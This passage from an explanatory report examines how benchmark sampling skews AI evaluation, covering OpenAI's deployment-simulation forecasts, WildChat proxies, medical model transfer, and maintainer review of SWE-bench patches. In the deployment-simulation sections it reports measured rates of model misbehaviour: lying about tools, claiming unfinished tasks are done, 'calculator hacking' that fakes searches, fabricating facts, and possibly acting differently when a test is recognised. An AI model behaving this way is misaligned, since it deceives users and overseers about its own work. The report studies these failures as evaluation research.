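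With about 250 items or more, random subsets were competitive with the chosen ones on the three larger benchmarks, and every method could rank models whose scores differed by about 2 points. By 1,000 items, Anchor Points had become the worst method. Nearly half of its groups then contained a single item, while the largest tenth contained half the benchmark, so a few chosen items each represented many others. Yauney and colleagues split their models into source and new ones at random, which favours the chosen subsets. Even so, 25 items could not reliably rank about half the pairs among 32 similar-sized models on MMLU-Pro.

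A random subset can still be unrepresentative by chance. *HoloCosm* (2026) points out that developers usually draw one subset and reuse it for every model, so a poor draw affects all their results. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) separates out the error that all models share because the subset is easier or harder than the full benchmark. This shared error shifts every score equally, so it does not change the ranking. A larger sample reduces both the shared error and the remaining error, but not any bias in the full benchmark.

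## Test scores compared with results in use

The only direct way to measure how much a benchmark's selection distorts its scores is to compare them with results from actual use. Outside researchers can rarely do this, because people's conversations with AI systems are private. OpenAI has access to such conversations, and in June 2026 it published an unusually detailed comparison of how often ChatGPT misbehaves. Although the comparison doesn't cover how often ChatGPT answers correctly, the sampling problem is the same. Developers usually test for misbehaviour with prompts they expect to be difficult or dangerous, or that have caused failures before. Like Humanity's First Exam, such tests don't show how often a model will fail in ordinary conversations.

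### Replaying conversations with an unreleased model

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) pick random user messages from recent conversations with a model already in use and delete everything after each message. An unreleased model then writes the next reply.

Another language model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades the replies, using separate instructions for each of 20 kinds of failure. These include disallowed content, such as hate speech, and dishonest behaviour, such as claiming to have finished an unfinished task. The share of replies it flags is the forecast. After release, GPT-5 Thinking grades replies from real traffic using the same instructions, and the researchers compare the two rates. Keeping the grading fixed removes one common reason for test results to differ from results in actual use.

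The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models of the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. It left out business customers, API traffic, the coding tool Codex, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. The forecasts and the later rates both describe this filtered traffic, so their agreement can't show whether the filtering introduced a bias.

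Within that traffic, the replayed conversations closely resemble real ones. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real ones and at least 98.9% of the items in each group of traditional evaluations. This is useful because a model that recognises a test may behave differently.

### Predicting directions and rates

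Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts from deployment simulation with a baseline that OpenAI calls Challenging Prompts, which consists of real prompts on which earlier models had failed. When a failure's rate in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, deployment simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the baseline.

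Those percentages come from 13 cases, of which the simulation predicted 12 correctly and the baseline 7. The cases are pooled over three releases, two of which the researchers analysed in retrospect. Three of the baseline's six misses concern extremist content. No model had failed any of the challenging prompts on that subject, so the baseline predicted no change each time. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in 9 cases out of 10 and the baseline in 7. When small changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 cases out of 27 and the baseline in 16.

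For the chance that a new forecast will have the right direction, 74% (20 out of 27) is a better estimate than 92%. The 92% figure counts only large changes, which is a form of selection on the outcome, since nobody knows before a release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5.

Predicting the rates themselves is harder. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically be about 15 or 6.7. Some errors were much larger. The table shows seven of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies.

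| Failure | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

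In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation's forecast of how often this would happen was too low by a factor of 21. The forecast rates of calculator hacking, emotional reliance and fabricated facts were all below GPT-5.2's, but the actual rates were well above GPT-5.2's. However, the simulation clearly forecast that lying about tools would triple.

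Across 60 forecasts for three models, predicted and actual failure rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. However, even a crude forecast could get the broad pattern right, because some failures are always much more common than others. GPT-5.4, for example, fabricated facts about 87 times as often as it gave unsafe help with self-harm.

A better test compares the simulation with a forecast of no change. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the number of failures they later observed. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat the no-change forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It won in 8 of the 11 categories where the failure rate changed at least 1.5-fold, and in 3 of the other 9. Grouping the categories this way favours the simulation, because the no-change forecast must be wrong by at least 1.5-fold in the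 first group. The method seems more useful for warning of large changes than for estimating rates precisely.

The timing of the forecasts weakens the evidence slightly. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts before GPT-5.4's release, then improved the simulation and replaced those forecasts about six weeks later, before looking at the results. The original forecasts beat Challenging Prompts in seven of the nine categories where a comparison was possible, but the overall advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

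### Where the forecasts went wrong

Replaying conversations makes it possible to separate two sources of error. Let r(X→Y) be the failure rate when model X replies to conversations collected from model Y, and r(X) the rate when X is in use. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was r(5.4→5.2), and its error is the product of two ratios:

r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

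The first bracket compares the same model on old and new conversations, so it measures the effect of a change in what users say to the model. The second compares simulated and real replies to conversations from the same release, so it measures how closely the simulation matches the system in use.

For GPT-5.4, most of the largest errors came from the second ratio. With a perfect simulation, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the test replies and the software that serves ChatGPT. The test therefore needed a system that matched the one in use, as well as a representative sample of requests.

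Old conversations may not always be a good guide to new ones. The models in the study succeeded each other within months and had similar uses. A major new feature could prompt people to ask for things they had never asked for.

Coding agents are harder to simulate because one task can involve hundreds of calls to outside tools. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict, so Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools' responses. At first, a GPT-5.4 judge mistook the simulated run for the real one in 11.6% of pairs. When the imitating model also had the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool responses and read-only network access, the figure rose to 49.5%. This is close to the 50% expected if the judge could not tell the runs apart, though a stronger judge might still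 find differences.

OpenAI has since used the method on newer models. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks produced about half as many serious warnings for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. Customers may use coding agents differently from OpenAI.

### Failures too rare to sample

If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a random sample of one million has about a 9.5% chance of containing it (1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰). The same failure would occur about ten times a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations. OpenAI states that its experiments could not be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

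Finding a new kind of failure takes more examples than counting a known one. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 conversations for new kinds of failure, and assumed that their audit would detect any that appeared at least ten times. If so, they could rule out new failures that occur more often than about once in 35,000 conversations. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 would appear about seven times, and the audit might miss it. The only evidence that the audit works is a retrospective run on a simulation of GPT-5.1, which showed that it would have found calculator hacking before the model's release.

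The researchers suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling, which is importance weighting with known selection probabilities. This would let them measure rare failures with fewer samples. The method can't detect a failure that only a new feature triggers, because the old conversations contain no examples of it. OpenAI therefore continues to use deliberately hostile tests alongside the simulation.

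### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private traffic, but they can use WildChat, a public set of one million conversations. Its makers collected them between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their chats published. WildChat is a convenience sample. People may avoid sensitive subjects when they know others will read their chats, and the chats are now more than two years old.

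In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) compared how often models fail on public conversations with how often they fail in private traffic. They took about 100,000 random conversations from the public WildChat dataset and had five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking, each write a new final reply. A GPT-5 Thinking grader checked the replies for 19 kinds of failure. They estimated the private failure rates from about 200,000 or more conversations per model.

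Failure rates estimated from the public sample had a correlation of 0.65 with the private rates, and 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the private rate. That is accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but for a failure with a private rate of 20 in 100,000, estimates within that factor could be anywhere from about 2 to 220 in 100,000.

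For the three models that Williams and colleagues tested both ways, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, WildChat correctly predicted which would fail less often, while chance would give 50%. A buyer could use it as a rough guide, but not to choose between two similar models.

WildChat is least reliable for failures connected with tools and long tasks. Sheahan and Carroll put six of their categories in this group, including lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work, and report errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. A few extreme misses probably explain much of that figure, since the average error across all eight misalignment categories was only 3.6-fold. Larger errors in this group still make sense, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had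 no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. But WildChat reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at close to its real rate, so it isn't unreliable for every failure that involves tools.

External auditors also cannot see the models' private reasoning, which can show whether a false statement was deliberate. Hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error on misalignment from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. In one category, concealed uncertainty, the error roughly tripled.

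Sheahan and Carroll then used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 Thinking as the judge. Eleven of the models also had results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in artificial scenarios, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. This is weaker evidence than the comparison with private traffic, because nobody checked the other companies' scores against their models' behaviour in use. Both methods may mainly reflect general quality. The judge may also have favoured OpenAI's models. Replacing it with o3 barely changed the ranking, but this doesn't rule out bias because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

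### A pneumonia detector in another hospital

Medical researchers had met similar problems years earlier, when they took models that worked in one hospital and tried them in another. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or both. They tested each network on new patients from the same source and on X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana. Each score is an AUC, the chance that the network ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it.

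| Training data | New patients from the same source | Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Combining X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH appeared to improve the network greatly, but mostly because it could tell the two hospitals apart. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of NIH's. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without using any information about the lungs, gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test set.

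This is because about 91.5% of the combined data's pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and 79.9% of the X-rays without pneumonia came from NIH. A rule that predicts pneumonia for every Mount Sinai X-ray and for no NIH X-ray gives only two scores, so its AUC is the average of these two shares, 0.857, which is close to the result on the test set. The source hospital was thus a leakage feature, and a network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify it from the X-rays was right on more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. The network trained on the combined data had an AUC of only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH, where knowing the hospital could not help.

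This shortcut may not have caused the drop observed in Indiana. Indiana's data included only 39 pneumonia cases, so the 95% interval around the 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885. The labelling methods also differed, since human curators labelled Indiana's X-rays from written reports while software labelled the others.

Zech and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment, in which they drew equal numbers of patients from NIH and Mount Sinai and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between them. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the network did about equally well on new patients from those hospitals and on patients in Indiana. When the rates differed roughly tenfold, its score on the two original hospitals rose, but its score in Indiana did not. This is much stronger evidence that the way the team combined the data had inflated the test score.

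The question remained open, and later work studied it with other diseases and equipment. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* (Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues, 2024) used COVID-19 X-rays from several models of X-ray machine.

### A sepsis alarm and the doctors who respond to it

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a maker of hospital records software, released a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues published an outside validation in 2021. Other teams followed, including Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, who studied two county emergency departments in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024). *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation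 of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in such validations range from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists several possible reasons for the poor results. The model may not have transferred well between hospitals, and Epic had judged it against outcome labels that did not match clinical definitions of sepsis. The model also used antibiotic orders to make its predictions. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model could score well by detecting their suspicion instead of warning them.

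Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same visits. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 from its own tests, so this time the outside results broadly matched the developer's. All four systems had adjusted the model before using it, so the study doesn't show how well it works without adjustment.

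Even these results depend on which patients the study counted. The model can't give reliable predictions in the first hour without a blood count, so the study excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count yet. At the University of Michigan, these patients made up 30.1% of the sepsis cases. The study set the alarm to catch 60% of the remaining cases. If the excluded patients count as missed, the alarm caught about 42% of all cases (0.6 × 69.9%).

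The results also depend on what is counted. When each hospital visit was counted once, 13% to 26% of the patients who set off the alarm had sepsis. When each prediction was counted separately, and sepsis had to begin within four hours, staff would have to check 24 to 69 alerts to find one case. *Transforming sepsis management*, a 2025 review, adds that the prevalence of sepsis and the definition of a case strongly influence such figures.

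Once the alarm is in use, it can affect the records used to judge its accuracy. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics and the patient's organs were failing. An alarm may prompt a doctor to place those orders, which can turn the patient into a recorded case and make the alarm look correct. Early treatment could also prevent organ failure, making a useful warning look like a false one. The overall rate of sepsis did not change noticeably after the new version came into use, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out the possibility that these effects cancelled each other out.

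### The same patches under different judges

A test score can exceed results in use even when the tasks are identical. SWE-bench Verified gives AI agents real problems from open-source software projects and runs automated tests on the patches (code changes) they submit. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked whether the projects' maintainers would accept the patches.

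Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by five models and 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, without being told which were written by AI. They approved only 68% of the human patches. METR used this figure to adjust the models' scores for inconsistent or unusually strict reviewing. If maintainers approved 34% of a model's patches, for example, its adjusted score would be 50%.

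On average, the adjusted approval rate was 24 points below the automated score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Even after allowing for noise in the reviews, roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted into the projects.

Task selection can't explain this gap, because both scores cover the same patches for the same problems. The maintainers applied a broader standard and rejected some patches for untidy code or for ignoring a project's conventions, which the tests were never meant to check. They rejected others for failing to solve the problem or breaking something else, faults that the tests had missed.

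Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI warns that tests written to check one particular change may reject other valid solutions. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. In a small, non-random check, it found valid patches among the failures for only 1 of 27 problems.

Judging code by maintainers' decisions instead of automated tests may change models' rankings as well as their scores. METR estimated the length of task each model could complete half the time, measured by how long a person would need. Under the automated tests, the estimates were 39 minutes for GPT-5 and 35 minutes for Claude Opus 4. Under the maintainers' decisions, they were 2 minutes for GPT-5 and 4 minutes for Claude Opus 4. METR regards these estimates as unstable, so the reversal is only suggestive, but it is consistent with the finding that GPT-5's code was less tidy.

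The study does not show that the agents could not write acceptable patches, because they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is well behind today's best. The maintainers also worked without the projects' usual automatic checks, and SWE-bench contains only a selection of problems, so the maintainers' approval rate doesn't describe software work in general.

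### What a gap cannot show by itself

Suppose a company's support assistant scores 90% on a test, but customers judge only 75% of its answers satisfactory. To find out why, the company could have the test's graders mark the assistant's answers to real requests and have customers judge its answers to the test questions. These invented results show what it might find.

| | Test's graders | Customers |
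|---|---|---|
| Test questions | 90% | 86% |
| Real requests | 82% | 75% |

Changing the questions first lowers the score by 8 points, and then changing the judges lowers it by another 7. In the opposite order, changing the judges lowers it by 4 points and changing the questions by 11. The share of the 15 points that selection explains depends on the order because customers are especially dissatisfied with answers to the kinds of request that the test left out. A company that knows only the two scores, 90% on the test and 75% in use, can't tell whether selection explains most of the gap or none of it.

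Users can change what they ask a model in response to how well it answers. Suppose that 300 of an assistant's 1,000 weekly requests concern tax, and that it answers half of those correctly and 90% of the rest. Its accuracy is 78%. If half the people with tax questions go elsewhere, accuracy rises to about 83%, although the assistant has not improved. The remaining requests accurately represent what people now ask the assistant, but they under-represent the tax questions people need answered.

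Results in use also change over time. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of failure varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Seasonal uses or news may explain some of this, but OpenAI also updated its models' instructions during those weeks, so the figures can't separate the effects of users' behaviour from those of the company's own changes. Running an old and a new model on the same recent conversations would remove differences in the requests, but it wouldn't show what people would have asked if they had been using the other model all along.

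## Surveys of how benchmarks are sampled and what they cover

Several teams have surveyed how benchmark makers chose their items and what the items are about. Anyone can check this, even though few researchers can see how a model performs in use. The surveys found that random sampling is rare and that benchmarks concentrate on tasks that are easy to collect and mark.

### How 445 benchmarks chose their items

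Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. They used GPT-4o mini to screen out papers that did not introduce a suitable benchmark, which left 522. Then 29 experts read those, rejected 77, and answered questions about the rest, including how the makers had selected their items. Many benchmarks combined several selection methods.

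| Method | What the makers do | Share that used it | Share that used nothing else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | Define a range of tasks and deliberately pick items from across it | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| Criterion | Keep items from a larger set if they meet stated rules | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Convenience | Take data that is readily available | 27.0% or 39.3% | 12.3% |
| Random | Define a range of tasks and draw items from it by chance | 17.1% | 7.0% |

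The convenience row has two figures because the paper is inconsistent. In their recommendations, Bean and colleagues write that 27.0% of benchmarks used convenience samples. In their results, that 27.0% is in addition to the 12.3% that used only convenience samples, which would make the total 39.3%.

The 17.1% includes stratified sampling, in which makers draw separately from each subgroup. The figure probably overstates how many benchmarks are probability samples of their target population, because a random draw can only represent the list it came from. One of the paper's examples of random sampling is a benchmark on turning informal text into academic prose, whose makers drew their text from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers. A sample from that database can't represent the emails and rough notes that people may also want to make more formal.

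A convenience sample also reflects choices made for another purpose. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators, whose setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model could therefore do well on AIME and fail at similar problems with larger numbers, which are harder for language models. A model with a calculator would avoid this weakness, but the exam would still contain only numbers that suit working by hand.

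Such choices can pass from one benchmark to the next, since 42.6% of the benchmarks reused data from earlier ones. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

These percentages are rough. Two experts independently coded a random sample of 46 papers, and the question about sampling had the second-lowest agreement of 30 questions. The sets of methods they chose overlapped by only 37.8% on average. Even when Bean and colleagues counted any overlap above 30% as agreement, the experts agreed on only about 56% of papers, compared with the 50% that the measure assumes would occur by chance. The categories are hard to separate, because a team that filters an existing dataset has arguably used both convenience and criterion sampling. The review is still reasonable evidence that random sampling is uncommon.

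It also counts an obscure benchmark as heavily as one that every developer uses, and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to a conference.

### Agent benchmarks and the US job market

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared the tasks in 43 AI agent benchmarks with the work people do in the United States. They used O\*NET, a government database of the tasks and activities in 1,016 occupations, and official figures on employment and pay. They built two lists from these sources, one of 23 broad fields of work and one of 41 skills.

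The benchmarks contain 72,342 tasks, many of them nearly alike. For the larger benchmarks, Wang and colleagues therefore sampled tasks in batches of five until new batches added little variety, which gave them 10,288 tasks in total. GPT-5 then assigned each task to one or more fields and skills. When people checked 90 of these assignments, they agreed with the model about 90% of the time. Some tasks were ambiguous, such as "Build a music recommendation system", which could count as media work or as programming.

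Computer and mathematical work, mainly programming, had far more benchmark tasks than any other field, although it accounts for only 7.6% of US employment. Other fields had very few tasks, even where people do most of the work on computers.

| Field | Share of the work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
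| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the skew mainly to convenience, since benchmark makers prefer tasks they can describe briefly and mark automatically. Checking whether code passes its tests is easier to automate than judging whether a manager made a sensible decision.

Adding tasks of the same kind does not widen a benchmark's coverage. WebShop, a simulated shopping site, has 12,251 tasks in 2 of the 23 fields, while GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks, has only 220 tasks in 11 fields. All 43 benchmarks together include tasks from 13 fields.

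Wang and colleagues report that benchmarks concentrate on "getting information" and "working with computers", which they estimate make up 3.1% and 2.4% of employment. An equal split among 41 skills would give each 2.4%, so these two are about as important in the job market as the average skill. The imbalance comes from how often benchmarks test them and how rarely they test skills that involve dealing with other people.

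Employment is also a questionable target population for an AI agent. The number of managers in a country doesn't show what managers would ask an agent to do, and a company that sells a coding agent has good reason to test it on code. Wang and colleagues included only benchmarks that require an agent to act over several steps. They acknowledge that many of the thinly covered fields already have plenty of single-step tests, so models may still be tested on law even if there are few legal tasks for agents. The tasks that do come from a field may not be typical of it, since many benchmark tasks are simplified versions of the real work.

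The survey is most useful as a warning against broad claims. If a developer reports that an agent does well on "real-world work", a reader should check how much of that work was programming.

### Climate questions from textbooks and from users

Records of what people ask language models offer a closer comparison than job counts. Liu, Xie and Jiang (2026), in *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change*, compared 3,083 questions from ClimaQA, a benchmark of climate knowledge, with 6,070 real queries about climate change. The queries came from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, two public collections of conversations, and from ClimateQ&A, a service that answers climate questions from the French public. A language model labelled each question by its topic, what the person wanted, and the form of answer it called for.

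The benchmark questions and the real queries differed in topic, type of request and form of answer. Atmospheric science's share of the benchmark was about 63 percentage points larger than its share of the real queries. Users asked much more about climate policy and the switch to clean energy, which were almost absent from the benchmark. About 60% of the benchmark questions were requests for a fact, some 40 percentage points more than among the real queries, while users more often wanted general advice or help with a piece of writing. Users usually needed a paragraph or a list, whereas the benchmark questions required a number, a short statement or a choice between options.

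Liu and colleagues then looked only at questions about atmospheric science and found the same differences in what people wanted and in the form of the answers. Importance weights based on topic would therefore leave much of the mismatch in place. They would also work badly for policy questions, because the benchmark contains hardly any of them.

Language models generated ClimaQA's questions from textbooks to test graduate-level climate science, and the benchmark may represent that subject well. Its mismatch with the public's questions matters when someone uses a ClimaQA score to judge how well a model answers those questions. ClimaQA is the only benchmark in the comparison, so the result is weak evidence about climate benchmarks in general.

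The real queries also have selection problems. Half come from ClimateQ&A, but the mix of topics was very similar in all three collections, with cosine similarities of 0.94 to 0.98 (1 means identical proportions), so it is less likely that one unusual source produced the result. All three collections could still miss the same people, because their users chose to use particular services and let others study their questions, and most wrote in English. WildChat, for example, gave only a rough guide to failure rates in OpenAI's private traffic.

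### Safety prompts and ordinary conversations

AdvBench (520 prompts) and HarmBench (400 prompts) are widely used sets of requests that a model should refuse. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares them with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, using one similarity measure based on shared words and another based on a neural network's representation of meaning. Prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity of 0.18 on the first measure and 0.19 on the second. The similarity between benchmark prompts and real queries was 0.057 and 0.055.

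This shows that the benchmark prompts are repetitive, but it is weaker evidence that they are unlike real queries. Real queries cover so many subjects that two random ones would probably have little in common either, so the comparison needs the similarity between real queries as a baseline. Kaur also measured the distances between whole collections. AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as they were from the real queries (0.014 to 0.020), so a good result on one is a poor substitute for testing on the other.

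Safety tests are not meant to resemble ordinary traffic, and Kaur accepts this as a fair objection to the comparison. Most users never ask for help with a crime, so a random sample of conversations would contain few determined attempts to get it. An adversarial test could differ greatly from everyday use and still resemble what real attackers type, as its designers intend. Checking this resemblance would require a large public collection of real attacks. Kaur knows of none and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

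The mismatch becomes a problem when a developer treats a clean result as evidence about general use. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 independent prompts, the developer can be 95% confident that its rate of harmful answers to prompts of that kind is below 0.57%. The result places no limit on the rate in other conversations. A model could behave well on the requests in the test and badly on a type that the test almost never includes but users often send. Ruling this out requires an assumption about how the test prompts relate to users' conversations.

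### Inside the coding benchmarks

Agent benchmarks include a lot of programming, but only some kinds of it. *SWE-bench* (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects. It kept only those that resolved a reported issue and came with tests, at least one of which failed before the change and passed after it. The software also had to install and run without errors. This left 2,294 tasks, about 2.5% of the pull requests, and excluded any work that had no tests.

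The tasks are spread very unevenly across the 12 projects. Django, a toolkit for building websites, supplies 850 of the 2,294 tasks, or 37%, according to the research group Epoch AI. Its share rises to 46% in SWE-bench Verified, the version that METR's maintainers reviewed, according to *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026). *RealSWE* (2026) describes how 93 software developers made that version by checking a random sample of 1,699 tasks and removing those with vague descriptions or unsuitable tests, which left 500.

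If Django made up the usual 37% of the random sample, about 37% of its tasks passed the review, compared with 25% of the tasks from other projects. Perhaps Django's contributors describe problems more clearly. The review was meant to improve the quality of the tasks, but it also changed the mix of projects. If an agent solved 80% of Django tasks and 60% of the others, it would score 67.4% with the original mix and 69.2% with the new one. A company that doesn't use Django, but whose code resembles the other projects, should expect about 60%.

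*SWE-Compass* (2025) labelled 2,480 tasks from five coding benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, and classed every one as bug fixing. It probably defined bug fixing broadly, because SWE-bench's makers say their issues include feature requests. Application development accounted for 32.6% of the tasks, user interface design for 3.0% and databases for 2.9%.

Newer collections draw on more projects, which greatly reduces the influence of any single one. The official SWE-bench site lists a multilingual set with tasks from 42 projects in nine programming languages, and *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) offers 32,079 tasks from 3,617 projects in 20 languages. But the tasks still come from software that can be installed and tested automatically, so they leave out work that is hard to check this way.

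### Terminal-Bench and recordings of real sessions

Terminal-Bench tests agents that work by typing commands into a terminal, using tasks that experts write by hand. *TerminalWorld* (Chu, Hu et al., 2026) instead derives its tasks from recordings of terminal sessions that developers share on the website asciinema. A language model inferred the developer's goal in each recording and wrote a task with the same goal. An AI agent then rebuilt the software environment and wrote tests to check the outcome. This process produced 1,530 tasks from 80,870 recordings.

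Chu and colleagues compared TerminalWorld's 1,530 tasks with the 241 distinct tasks in Terminal-Bench. They found that Terminal-Bench under-represents several common kinds of work, such as managing containers (packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run), releasing software automatically and running cloud services. TerminalWorld's solutions use 1,280 different commands, 91% of which never appear in Terminal-Bench. Part of that difference comes from size, because 1,530 tasks would involve more commands than 241 even if both sets came from the same source.

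TerminalWorld's mix of tasks also differs from developers' everyday work. Developers chose which sessions to post, and most of the recordings are planned demonstrations, without the mistakes and dead ends of ordinary work. Chu and colleagues removed about 27% of the recordings because they involved full-screen programs such as text editors, which many developers use every day. They also removed sessions that depended on private software or unreachable web addresses, which probably excluded much cloud work. Of the final 1,530 tasks, only 26 are mainly about cloud services and 14 about releasing software, though TerminalWorld still covers these areas better than Terminal-Bench does.

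Chu and colleagues also compared scores, which most surveys of coverage do not. They ran eight models on 200 manually checked TerminalWorld tasks and found that the results had a correlation of only 0.20 with the models' official Terminal-Bench scores. GPT-5.5 scored almost 83% on Terminal-Bench and 53.5% on TerminalWorld, while Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, scored 66.7% and 57.5%.

But with only eight models, the 95% interval around that correlation runs from about −0.6 to 0.8. Each TerminalWorld score has a margin of about ±7 points, and all eight scores are within 13.5 points of each other, so chance could explain much of the difference between the rankings. The 200 tasks were also chosen to be harder than the full set. The low correlation is a reason to distrust Terminal-Bench's ranking of similar models, but it does not establish that the two rankings are unrelated.

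### From a mismatch in topics to an error in a score

Suppose that topic k makes up a share bₖ of a benchmark and a share uₖ of the requests in use. Let aₖ be a model's accuracy on the benchmark's questions about that topic, and cₖ its accuracy on users' requests about it. The error in the benchmark score is then

Σ bₖaₖ − Σ uₖcₖ = Σ (bₖ − uₖ)aₖ + Σ uₖ(aₖ − cₖ)

The first sum on the right is the effect of the wrong mix of topics, and the second is the effect of asking the wrong kinds of question within each topic.

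Surveys of coverage estimate bₖ − uₖ, the difference in shares. They usually include no accuracy data, so they can't determine the size or sign of either sum. In the climate study, atmospheric science was over-represented by about 63 points. This would make a model's score about 6.3 points too high if the model were 10 points more accurate on atmospheric science than on everything else, and too low by the same amount if it were 10 points less accurate. It would have no effect on the score if the model were equally accurate on every topic.

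A benchmark can also match users' topics perfectly and still have a large error from the second sum. This would happen if the benchmark tested only factual recall on energy policy, and a model recalled the facts reliably but gave poor advice on the topic.

If a benchmark omits a topic entirely, it provides no aₖ for that topic, and the model's overall accuracy could lie anywhere in a range, as with the search queries that annotators discarded.

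The shares uₖ are also uncertain, because they come from public chat logs or employment figures that are themselves skewed. A company that keeps records of its customers' requests can measure its own shares. It can often find the aₖ too, since about 80% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed report separate scores for parts of the test. From the uₖ and aₖ, it can estimate the effect of the wrong mix for the topics the benchmark covers. To find the cₖ, it has to mark the model's answers to some of its customers' requests.

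## What a representative validation set requires

A company that marks its model's answers to customers' requests still has to decide which requests to mark. If staff pick memorable ones, or those that customers complained about, the new test will also have a selection bias. Survey statisticians avoid this with a probability sample, in which every case in the target population has a known, nonzero chance of being selected. Kawano and colleagues recommend probability samples as the foundation for evaluating AI systems, because nobody can tell from the marked answers alone how the cases were selected or whether a correction has removed the effects of that selection.

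### The population and the list

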